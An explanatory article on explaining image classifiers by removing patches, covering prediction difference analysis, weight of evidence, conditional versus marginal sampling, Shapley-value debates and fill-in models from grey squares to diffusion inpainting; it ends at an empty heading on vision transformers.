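# Explaining image classifiers by removing patches: prediction difference analysis and the dependence between neighbouring pixels

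## Explaining a classification by removing part of the image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ostrich" or "saxophone". Since about 2012, most such programs have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers set by training on labelled pictures. They can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from the arithmetic why a network classified a particular picture as an ostrich. One family of methods looks for an explanation by removing part of the picture, running the classifier again, and measuring how much the output changes.

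Inside a computer a picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for its amounts of red, green and blue. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. It takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers per picture. At the other end such a network has one number for each class (here 1,000 of them), known as the class score or logit. A last step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

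$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here **x** is the image, S_c is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Because the denominator includes every class, the probability of one class can fall even when its own score does not change. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes, the first class has a probability of 0.87. If the second score rises to 5, the probability of the first class drops to 0.50, although the evidence for it is unchanged.

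A relevance map is an array the size of the picture that scores each pixel or patch for its contribution to one classification. Each map is for one picture and one class, so a photograph has as many maps as the classifier has classes. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows a map for a photograph that Google's GoogLeNet network correctly labels "cockatoo". The bird's facial features support the label most strongly. Parts of its body are evidence against it, probably because they resemble a white wolf, the network's second-ranked label. In the terms of *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), such a map is post-hoc, because it leaves the trained classifier unchanged, and local, because it explains a single prediction.

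Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods that explain models by removing features. They found that each method is defined by how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarizes the results. They connect the underlying reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ only in whether some factor is present. With images, most of the difficulty is in choosing how to remove features, because an ordinary classifier cannot accept a picture with a pixel missing.

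### Treating a feature as unknown

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published the method now known as prediction difference analysis (PDA) in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*. It applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities, and a feature can be any input, such as a pixel or a patient's age. The prediction is p(c|**x**) when all features are known and p(c|**x**\i) when feature x_i is unknown, where **x**\i denotes all the other features. The difference between the two measures how much x_i mattered. Running the classifier once gives p(c|**x**). Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways to estimate p(c|**x**\i), which Zintgraf and colleagues review for use on images.

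The most direct way to remove a feature is to label it as missing. Some classifiers allow this. A naive Bayes classifier, for instance, multiplies together one factor per feature and can skip the factor for a missing feature. An ordinary image classifier needs a number in every input position and has not been trained to treat any number as "unknown", so it treats zero as a colour. Covert and colleagues describe one exception, INVASE, which uses a model trained with missing features, so that zero comes to mean a missing value.

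Retraining the classifier without the feature is possible in principle but impractical for every pixel. Zeiler and Fergus needed about 12 days to train their network on one graphics card of the time, so retraining it once for each of its 50,176 input pixels would have taken about 1,650 years. Faster hardware reduces that time, and the retrained networks could be reused for every later picture, so training time alone might not always rule the method out. A worse problem, which Covert and colleagues point out for separately trained models in general, is that the predictions do not come from the original classifier. A network trained without pixel i would learn to use the neighbouring pixels instead, and would probably do just as well. That would show that the task can be done without the pixel, but not whether the existing network uses it.

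That leaves averaging over the values the feature might have had:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

The method puts each possible value in the feature's place, runs the classifier each time, and averages the predictions, weighting each value by how probable it is given the rest of the picture. This is the usual way to handle an unknown quantity in probability theory, and Covert and colleagues argue that no other way of removing features agrees with the standard axioms. The method needs only the trained classifier and a supply of values. A pixel with 256 levels in each of three colours has nearly 17 million possible values, so in practice one averages over a small random sample.

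The weights are harder to come by. With thousands of features, a model of how each depends on all the others quickly becomes unmanageable, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko took a shortcut and treated the feature as independent of the rest:

$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{x_i} p(x_i)\; p(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}, x_i)$$

Now p(x_i) is simply how often the value turns up in the data, whatever surrounds it.

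### How large is a change in prediction?

Given the two predictions, it might seem that one only has to subtract. But there are several ways to subtract, and they disagree badly. Zintgraf and colleagues kept a measure from the 2008 paper, the weight of evidence:

$$\mathrm{WE}_i(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid \mathbf{x}) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}), \qquad \mathrm{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

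A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm has base 2, so the unit is the bit, and one bit means that knowing the feature doubles the odds of the class. A positive value means the feature is evidence for the class. If the value is negative, the feature is evidence against the class, and the classifier's probability for the class rises when the feature is unknown.

The idea also applies outside image classification. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) introduces it with the example of a cough as evidence of flu. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the odds of flu given the cough to the odds of flu without that information. By Bayes's theorem, this ratio is also how many times more common a cough is among people with flu than among people without it. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*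 (2026) still builds on this definition. For a pixel, the corresponding ratio is how many times more probable its value is, given the rest of the picture, if the picture shows class c than if it does not. This interpretation requires the full averaging formula, because the independence shortcut treats pixels as unrelated to one another.

One alternative is the difference in probability, and another is the difference in log-probability, log₂ p(c|**x**) − log₂ p(c|**x**\i). The table compares the measures for three drops in predicted probability. Its last column applies a correction, explained below, using Zeiler and Fergus's 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes.

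| Fall in the prediction | Probability | Log-probability (bits) | Log-odds (bits) | Log-odds, corrected (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.585 | 2.585 | 2.577 |
| 0.9999 to 0.9990 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 3.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.0010 to 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 3.322 | 3.323 | 3.313 |

In the first row, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a factor of 1.5 (0.585 bits), while the odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six (2.585 bits). That change could easily matter to someone relying on the answer. Hardly anyone would notice a fall from 0.9999 to 0.9990, but it is the larger change by weight of evidence, because the odds drop from 9,999 to 999, a factor of ten.

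When a classifier is nearly certain, its weight-of-evidence map can be full of strong colours that represent probability changes in only the third or fourth decimal place. This sensitivity is useful because, near a probability of 1, softmax compresses large changes in the class scores so much that a map of plain probability differences would be almost blank. Log-odds undo this compression. (With only two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two class scores, up to a constant factor.) But they don't make the fourth decimal trustworthy. And if the software scales each map's colours to that map's own largest value, an image whose label no single pixel could change looks just as striking as one whose label depends on a few pixels. Readers need the probabilities printed next to the map to tell the two apart.

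At a probability of exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite. To avoid this, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko first adjust every probability with the Laplace correction,

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. It looks like a technicality, and for the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 it is one. For the fall from 0.9999 to 0.9990 it removes more than two thirds of the weight of evidence, from 3.3 bits to about 1.0, and the ranking of the two changes flips. The reason is that with these values of N and K no corrected probability can exceed about 0.9992, so the formula compresses everything near certainty. The colours on a confident prediction's map therefore depend a good deal on the size of the training set and the number of classes, neither of which has anything to do with the picture.

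Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021; journal version 2022) chose log-probability instead in *PredDiff*, their reformulation of PDA. They argue that if two regions are independent given the class and the rest of the image, the measure of their joint effect should be zero. This holds for log-probabilities, as long as the two regions are filled in separately, but not for plain probabilities or log-odds. *PredDiff* keeps the Laplace correction, and before measuring anything it calibrates the classifier by rescaling all class scores by one common factor, so that the classifier's confidence better matches how often it is right.

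Log-probability is also lopsided, as the table's last two rows show. It barely changes when a probability near 1 shifts, but changes a lot when a probability near 0 shifts by the same amount. On a confidently classified picture, the map for the winning class will therefore be faint, while the map for some unlikely class may be vivid. That seems acceptable if the aim is to add up effects across regions. Log-odds give a more usable ranking for someone who only wants to know which parts of a picture support a near-certain label, provided they don't read much into the absolute size of the scores.

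### Covering with a grey square

Zeiler and Fergus had already used a simpler method to test whether their network located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply. With the face covered and the ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest group of units in the network's last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on a wheel.

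Grey-square occlusion is the case of the averaging formula in which one replacement value gets all the weight. In Covert and colleagues' scheme, occlusion and PDA use the same output and summarise it in the same way, and differ only in how they remove the feature. Occlusion needs only one run of the classifier per position, but the grey square also adds something new to the picture. When the probability falls, part of the fall may come from the added square rather than the loss of the dog's face, and the method cannot separate the two effects. Blücher and colleagues group occlusion with other methods that try a single replacement, and call these methods potentially unreliable because the probabilistic justification for averaging does not cover them.

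### Two faults when the features are pixels

The 2008 method averages properly in principle, but Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016) identify two difficulties with using it on images in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the 2017 paper. One is that it removes a single feature at a time. A network that takes in 50,000 pixels should hardly react when one of them is unknown, because the neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information. The problem also occurs outside images. Robnik-Šikonja's software package, *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, includes the method under the name EXPLAIN, with a warning that it may miss explanations that are expressed redundantly in the model.

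The other difficulty is the independence shortcut. Zintgraf and colleagues give the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky, which is very improbable in a real photograph, however common red may be in photographs overall. In an invented example, a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.90 when a certain sky pixel is blue and 0.40 when it is red. Judging by the surrounding sky, the pixel is blue with probability 0.99, so the proper average is 0.895 and the pixel's weight of evidence is only 0.08 bits. If red and blue are equally common in the data overall, the shortcut gives an average of 0.65 and a weight of evidence of 2.28 bits, nearly all of which comes from the classifier's response to a red pixel that is very unlikely to occur there.

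Zintgraf and colleagues made three changes in their 2017 paper. They replaced the shortcut with conditional sampling, which fills a gap with values that are probable given the pixels around it. They removed whole patches of connected pixels, sliding a square window over the picture so that the patches overlap. They also extended the measurement to units inside the network. Weight of evidence no longer applies there because a unit's value need not be a probability, so they used the activation difference, which is the change in a unit's value when part of its input is unknown.

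## Filling in a removed patch from the pixels around it

Conditional sampling needs a model of how a missing pixel depends on the rest of the picture, and a model that includes every other pixel is unmanageable. Zintgraf and colleagues got around this with two assumptions about photographs. They assumed that a pixel depends mostly on a small neighbourhood around it, so the fill-in model can ignore everything farther away. They also assumed that this dependence is the same everywhere in the picture, so one fill-in model serves every position. For a whole patch, the approximation is

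$$p(\mathbf{x}_w \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus w}) \approx p(\mathbf{x}_w \mid \hat{\mathbf{x}}_w \setminus \mathbf{x}_w)$$

Here **x**_w is the removed patch of k by k pixels, **x**\w is the rest of the picture, and **x̂**_w is a larger square of l by l pixels that contains the patch. The right-hand side uses only the pixels inside the larger square but outside the patch.

Both assumptions are reasonable for sky or grass. The assumption that a patch depends only on nearby pixels fails where distant parts of a picture predict each other, as one eye in a face predicts the other. A fill-in model limited to a narrow border does not use the visible eye, so it treats the hidden one as harder to predict than it is.

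The assumption about position fails when every picture has the same layout. Zintgraf and colleagues also explained a classifier of brain scans. Software had aligned the scans to a standard brain, so a given position always held roughly the same anatomy. They divided the scan volume into a grid of 20 by 20 by 20 blocks, made the fill-in values depend on the block as well as the neighbours, and found the resulting maps slightly easier to interpret.

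In the marginal sampling used for comparison, the replacement patch came from the same place in another photograph. The replacement therefore depended on the patch's position but not on its surroundings, the reverse of conditional sampling. The copied pixels fit each other because they come from a real photograph, but they don't fit the picture around them.

### The Gaussian patch model

Zintgraf and colleagues chose a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution for the fill-in model, which needs only an average for each variable and a covariance for each pair of variables. The covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together. With k = 10 and l = 14, the large square has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. The patch in the middle accounts for 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 of them, and the two-pixel-wide border around it accounts for the other 288.

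Write *a* for the patch and *b* for the border, and split the averages and covariances accordingly:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \begin{pmatrix} \boldsymbol{\mu}_a \\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{aa} & \Sigma_{ab} \\ \Sigma_{ba} & \Sigma_{bb} \end{pmatrix}$$

Once the border values **x**_b are known, the patch values again follow a normal distribution, with this mean and covariance:

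$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a \mid b} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_a + \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}_b - \boldsymbol{\mu}_b)$$

$$\Sigma_{a \mid b} = \Sigma_{aa} - \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{ba}$$

The mean is the average patch, shifted according to how far the border departs from the average border. If the border is bluer than usual, the expected patch is bluer too. The covariance is the ordinary variation among patches minus the part that the border accounts for. To score one patch, the software reads the 288 border values and computes the mean. It then draws 300 values at random from the distribution, puts them in the gap and runs the classifier. It does this ten times and averages the predictions to estimate p(c|**x**\w), which goes into the weight of evidence.

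In the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues estimated the averages and covariances from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs. The model has 588 averages and 173,166 distinct variances and covariances, so 25,000 patches with 588 numbers each is a fair amount of data for estimating them. Because the model doesn't depend on position, the software can compute the matrix products once and reuse them across the picture, except near the edges. There, the patch can't sit in the middle of the larger square, so the formulas need a different split between patch and border.

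The model needs little computation, but it is crude. Its mean is a weighted sum of border values, so it can continue a smooth colour gradient across the gap but cannot reconstruct a missing feature such as an eye. Its covariance does not depend on **x**_b, so the model adds the same amount of random variation to a gap in a clear sky as to a gap in a hedge, although the sky is far more predictable. It can also produce colour values outside the range from 0 to 255. Zintgraf and colleagues call the model simple and expect better generative models to improve the results. Inpainting networks and diffusion models have since become the obvious candidates.

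### Ostrich and saxophone

The published evidence that conditional sampling gives better maps is visual. Zintgraf and colleagues show marginal and conditional maps, with k = 10 and l = 14, for two photographs that GoogLeNet classifies correctly, an ostrich and a saxophone. The conditional maps are more concentrated around the object. In the marginal map of the saxophone, pixels that are very easy to predict from their neighbours also get high scores. The 2016 version has a similar comparison for three networks and describes the conditional maps as sharper. The other experiments in both versions use only conditional sampling.

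These pictures show that the choice of sampling changes the map, but without an accompanying measurement they don't establish which map describes GoogLeNet better. A map concentrated on the object isn't necessarily more accurate, since a classifier may well rely on the background. Zintgraf and colleagues note that their method highlights whatever the classifier uses, which can include the context. A sharper map is also expected from the arithmetic of conditional sampling, which lowers the scores of all predictable pixels, including those in smooth backgrounds.

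The choice between conditional and marginal sampling may matter less with larger patches. Blücher and colleagues also compared the two visually on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with each image divided into about 50 superpixels. Their conditional model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to generate plausible digits, and their marginal one copied values from other training images. The relevance maps were very similar, but the conditional ones were more targeted, which Blücher and colleagues attribute to the conditional fill-ins being more realistic and less varied. In a visual comparison on five randomly chosen bird photographs, marginal sampling again spread the relevance farther from the bird.

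### Two pixels that nearly agree

An example with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, makes the difference easier to see. Suppose each pixel has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95, so they nearly always have similar values. The "classifier" adds them, f = x₁ + x₂. In the picture being explained, both pixels equal 1, so the output is 2. For simplicity, the score is the output minus its average after removal.

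With marginal sampling, the replacement for x₁ averages 0 whatever x₂ is. The output falls from 2 to an average of 1, so x₁ scores 1. With conditional sampling, the Gaussian formula gives a replacement that averages 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, because x₁ is probably close to 1 when x₂ = 1. The output falls only to an average of 1.95, so x₁ scores 0.05. x₂ gets the same scores by symmetry. Under conditional sampling, the two pixels' scores add up to 0.10, even though the pixels produce the entire output of 2.

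But removing both pixels at once leaves no neighbour to fill them in from. Both replacements then average 0, so the output falls to 0 and the pair scores 2 under either kind of sampling.

Blücher and colleagues derive the general rule for a linear function, f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_N x_N. The score for removing a set S of features is

$$\sum_{j \in S} \beta_j \left( x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus S}] \right)$$

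Each term multiplies how strongly the function uses a pixel by how far the pixel's value is from the value predicted from the remaining pixels, so the term is zero if either factor is zero. This is why, as Zintgraf and colleagues remark, a pixel becomes relevant under conditional sampling only if the classifier needs it to predict the class and it is hard to predict from its neighbours.

The second factor can also be large. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 in the same function, the output is 0 and x₂ predicts a value of −0.95 for x₁. Conditional removal of x₁ therefore lowers the average output to −1.95, and x₁ scores 1.95, about 39 times its score in the picture with two equal pixels. The marginal score is 1 in both pictures. Under the Gaussian model, two pixels would almost never differ this much, because their difference is more than six standard deviations from its average. But real photographs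 contain such jumps wherever one object ends and another begins. This agrees with Zintgraf and colleagues' finding that, when they removed single pixels with conditional sampling, the highest-scoring 5 percent of pixels lay mainly along the outlines of objects.

The table collects these cases, along with two for a function that ignores x₁, which come up below.

| Function | Values (x₁, x₂) | Removed | Marginal score | Conditional score |
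|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | x₁ | 1 | 0.05 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | both | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, −1) | x₁ | 1 | 1.95 |
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, −1) | both | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | (1, 1) | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | (1, 1) | x₂ | 1 | 0.05 |

Conditional sampling therefore needs patches more than marginal sampling does. If the software removes one pixel at a time and the fill-in model is good, the replacement is nearly the same as the original pixel, and the map is almost blank except along edges. Random error makes this worse, because with ten draws the conditional score of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.10. The pair's score of 2 has a standard error of about 0.6.

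A wider gap is harder to fill because the pixels that would best predict its middle are missing too. Take a long row of pixels in which the correlation is 0.95 between neighbours and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. When one pixel is missing, its two neighbours leave about 5 percent of its variance unexplained. When ten in a row are missing, the nearest visible pixels leave about 27 percent unexplained in the middle of the gap.

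A patch can still score 0 when the classifier uses every pixel in it, because the score is one number for the whole patch. In the fourth row of the table, the pixels are 1 and −1, and removing the pair scores 0 because their contributions cancel.

### True to the classifier or true to the data

Quite a few researchers think marginal sampling is the right choice in principle, although so far it has looked like a poor substitute for conditional sampling. The dispute is mostly about Shapley values, which divide an output among features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. Only some of the arguments apply to patch removal, and the two-pixel picture helps show which.

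Suppose instead that the function is f = x₂, which ignores x₁, and that both pixels are 1. Removing x₁ doesn't change the output, whatever values replace it, so x₁ scores zero under either kind of sampling. Blücher and colleagues show that this holds for any function and any set of features that the function doesn't use.

The conditional Shapley value of x₁, however, is 0.475. If x₁ becomes known first, the expected output rises from 0 to 0.95, because x₁ = 1 suggests that x₂ is close to 1. If x₁ becomes known after x₂, the expected output does not change. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.95 and 0. A formula for two correlated features derived in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) also gives 0.475. The pixel x₂, which produces the whole output, gets only slightly more, 0.525. With marginal sampling, the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂.

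To Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, a result like 0.475 is simply wrong. Their own example is starker: x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the function returns x₁, and the unused copy still receives half the credit. They trace the error to a confusion between observing and intervening. To observe that one pixel is bright is to learn something about its neighbours. To set the pixel to a bright value inside the computer leaves the neighbours as they were. An explanation of a program, they argue, concerns the second kind of change, because the inputs cause the output, and the way the inputs came to be correlated in the outside world has no bearing on how the program works. In the notation of causal inference, where *do* marks an intervention,

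$$\mathbb{E}\left[f \mid do(\mathbf{x}_K)\right] = \sum_{\mathbf{x}'} p(\mathbf{x}')\, f(\mathbf{x}_K, \mathbf{x}'_{\setminus K})$$

Here K is the set of features that keep their actual values. The right-hand side takes all the other features from another input **x**′, which is drawn without regard to the values of the features in K. This is marginal sampling. Rozenfeld adds that the conditional Shapley value for two features equals an average over two invented causal stories, one where x₁ influences x₂ and one where x₂ influences x₁.

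The argument for conditional sampling is that marginal sampling produces unrealistic images. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show images that keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and take the rest from other digits. These images don't look like any digit. A neural network has not been trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may have little to do with how it treats real images. Frye and colleagues call this a garbage-in-garbage-out problem.

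They also built a test with a known answer. Each data point has 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, which make up 1 percent of the points, the first five features indicate the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. The marginal values failed because mixing features from different points created new outliers, so the detector responded to disagreements that were not in the original point. Pasting a piece of one photograph into another carries the same risk.

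Someone can also exploit how a classifier behaves on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models whose makers altered them to behave differently on such inputs. On real data, these models rely entirely on a sensitive feature such as race, but marginal Shapley values give that feature no credit. Frye and colleagues produced a related effect with census data by fine-tuning a network that predicts income so that it no longer depended on the entry for sex. The marginal score for sex was then zero, yet the network still made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of people, presumably because other entries stand in for sex.

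The disagreement is about whether two classifiers that behave identically on all real data should have the same explanation. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Then x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ are three different programs that give the same output on every real picture. At (1, 1), marginal sampling assigns the pixels scores of 1 and 1 for x₁ + x₂, 2 and 0 for 2x₁, and 0 and 2 for 2x₂. Conditional Shapley values are 1 and 1 for all three. The marginal scores are necessary for understanding how the program works, but someone who wants to know what information predicts the answer will consider the three programs equivalent and may find the difference between them distracting.

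Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the purpose, and they support each with an experiment. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan, then reset each hypothetical applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values. Following the marginal scores lowered the predicted risk much faster, because conditional scores partly go to features that the model doesn't use. In the second, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000 and tried to recover those genes from a trained model. They recovered more of them with conditional scores, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and conditional scores spread the credit to the rest.

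Two recent papers still treat the choice between marginal and conditional replacement as a matter of purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) assigns marginal scores to debugging and conditional scores to measuring how well a feature predicts the output under the observed data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal replacement by default and also examines the effect of conditional replacement.

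### What carries over to patch removal

Prediction difference analysis gives unused features a score of zero under either kind of sampling, so the complaint about them doesn't apply to it. The census example doesn't favour conditional removal either, because removing the entry for sex has no effect on a network that ignores it, however well the fill-in model reconstructs the entry. Only the conditional Shapley value would reveal such a network's indirect dependence on sex.

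The argument about unrealistic inputs does apply to photographs, and it is a strong one there. Rozenfeld regards the problem as a practical difficulty that better data or models can often reduce. That may be fair for a table with a few columns, but a patch pasted into a photograph usually adds four visible edges, and image classifiers respond to edges.

The serious objection to conditional removal is that it gives low scores to redundant pixels that the classifier uses. In the first row of the table, x₁ supplies half of the output but scores 0.05. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the same problem with four features, of which the function uses three. When the correlation between every pair is 0.9, conditionally removing any single feature has only a small effect, because the other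 three stand in for it. The paper also classes the patch method of Zintgraf and colleagues as conditional removal, but of a group of features together.

Blücher and colleagues count this behaviour as a strength. As two features become perfect copies, their individual scores shrink to zero, whereas Shapley values divide the credit between them. They argue that any such division is ambiguous without further assumptions about cause and effect. A nonzero score is at least certain to come from the classifier, so they describe their method as true to both the model and the data.

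That seems right about high scores, but it doesn't help with low ones. A high conditional score shows that the classifier uses the patch and that the surroundings don't supply the same information. A low score could mean that the classifier ignores the patch, or that it relies on the patch heavily and the fill-in model reconstructed it well. Someone checking whether a medical classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan needs to distinguish these cases. A better fill-in model makes this harder because it reconstructs more of what was removed. If the label is partly visible around a small gap, a good enough model will complete it.

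Larger patches reduce the disagreement between marginal and conditional scores because they remove redundant pixels together. In the two-pixel picture, the two scores are equal once both pixels are removed. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) mentions the more general idea of grouping features that depend on one another and scoring each group as a unit. *GRANITE* (2026) instead divides the possible inputs into regions where the two kinds of explanation differ as little as possible. In photographs, some dependence always remains because the pixels just inside a patch resemble those just outside it.

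One can also compute both the marginal and conditional maps, as Blücher and colleagues did in their experiments. For the function x₁ + x₂, the gap between a marginal score of 1 and a conditional score of 0.05 correctly shows that the function uses the pixel and that the pixel's value can be predicted from its neighbour. The gap is harder to interpret for a real network, because a patch copied from another photograph can change the output just because it looks out of place.

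## Choosing a fill-in model that does not mislead the classifier

Any filling, whether a grey square or a patch copied from another photograph, can itself change the classifier's output. Part of any patch's score may therefore come from the new pixels, so a good fill-in model produces pixels that have little effect of their own on the output.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for the errors that the filling causes. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. With half of each picture black, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff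 dwelling, depending on which squares were black. These predictions describe the black squares, which look a bit like a crossword, rather than the flatworm.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out squares of a picture, most of ResNet-50's new predictions had little to do with the original class once a quarter of the picture was black. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Filling the squares with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel worked about as badly as black. Blurring caused less bias, but only because it removes less information. People can often still guess the label of a completely blurred photograph.

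Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, also found that grey fill concentrates the labels in a few classes. They used LIME, a method that greys out random sets of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. The classifier labelled about 20.5 percent of 100,000 greyed pictures as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When a neural network filled in the same superpixels with plausible content, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

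Both experiments removed far more than prediction difference analysis does. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels covers only 0.2 percent of a 224 by 224 picture. The bias from one such patch must be much smaller, but so is the effect that the method measures. Agarwal and Nguyen also moved a single patch of 53 by 53 pixels across 1,000 photographs. At positions outside the box around the object, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.09 on average with a grey filling and by 0.04 with a plausible one. Some of that gap may come from background evidence that the plausible filling restored, but the grey itself probably accounts for much of it.

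### From a constant colour to diffusion

The table lists the main fill-in models in order of complexity.

| Fill-in model | What the filling depends on | Several different fillings per gap | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Nothing | No | None |
| Piece of another photograph | At most, the position in the picture | Yes | A store of photographs |
| Colour from the same picture | The picture's overall colours | Yes | Almost none |
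| Classical inpainting | Pixels near the gap | No | Little |
| Diffusion inpainting | All visible pixels | Yes | Seconds per filling on a graphics card |

Filling a removed patch with a constant colour takes no account of the surrounding pixels, and the choice of colour is arbitrary. Jain and colleagues produced LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours. The patches ranked most important agreed between colours barely more than randomly chosen patches would.

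A flat colour also leaves the outline of whatever it covers. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs and filled the hole in several ways. The classifier Inception-v3 recognised 92.3 percent of the original birds, and it still gave the correct class for 26.4 percent of the pictures after blurring, 13.3 percent after greying, 8.9 percent after inpainting and 4.4 percent after filling with random noise. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), a classifier given only the shapes of the removed regions reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images. The low figure for noise in the bird experiment doesn't make it the best filling, because noise can drive a classifier away from the correct class without being neutral.

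Filling the removed patch with a piece of another photograph requires only a random draw from stored pictures. But the piece clashes with its surroundings, and it may contain part of an object from another class, which then counts as evidence for that class.

Filling the whole patch with one colour picked at random from the same picture is a small step towards conditional sampling. In a beach photograph the fill will be blue or sand-coloured, but a patch of sky may well become sand-coloured. The result is still a flat square with visible edges.

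Classical inpainting works inwards from the edge of the gap, computing each missing pixel from known pixels nearby. It continues smooth colours well, but it smears textures across wide gaps and can't restore a completely hidden part of an object. The Gaussian model of Zintgraf and colleagues has similar strengths and weaknesses, except that it can produce many different fillings. Simple inpainting is still used for small pictures. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) fills in regions to find hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a classifier, and uses diffusion only for high-resolution images because it adds computation with little benefit at low resolution.

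Neural networks can also fill in textures and whole object parts. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared three generative fill-in models with the average colour, blurring and random colours. Its method searches for a small region that preserves the classification when a fill-in model supplies the rest of the image. On 1,971 photographs, the strongest generator, an image-completion network, gave maps with the smallest share outside the box around the object. However, as with the ostrich and the saxophone, a map that stays on the object is not necessarily more accurate.

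Diffusion models have since become the usual choice for realistic inpainting. They are trained to remove noise from pictures in small steps. To fill a gap, they start with pure noise there and gradually remove it, guided by the visible pixels. The filling can therefore respect dependence across the whole picture, for example by matching a missing eye to the visible one.

Generating the fillings takes time. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainting network needed 0.2 seconds per picture on one graphics card. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, cite five days on one A100 graphics card for 50,000 samples from Stable Diffusion, or 8.6 seconds per sample. A picture cut into 196 patches, with ten fillings for each, requires 1,960 fillings, which would take about six and a half minutes with Agarwal and Nguyen's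 network and 4.7 hours with Stable Diffusion. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues expect faster diffusion models to reduce the time by orders of magnitude.

### Leaving patches out of a vision transformer

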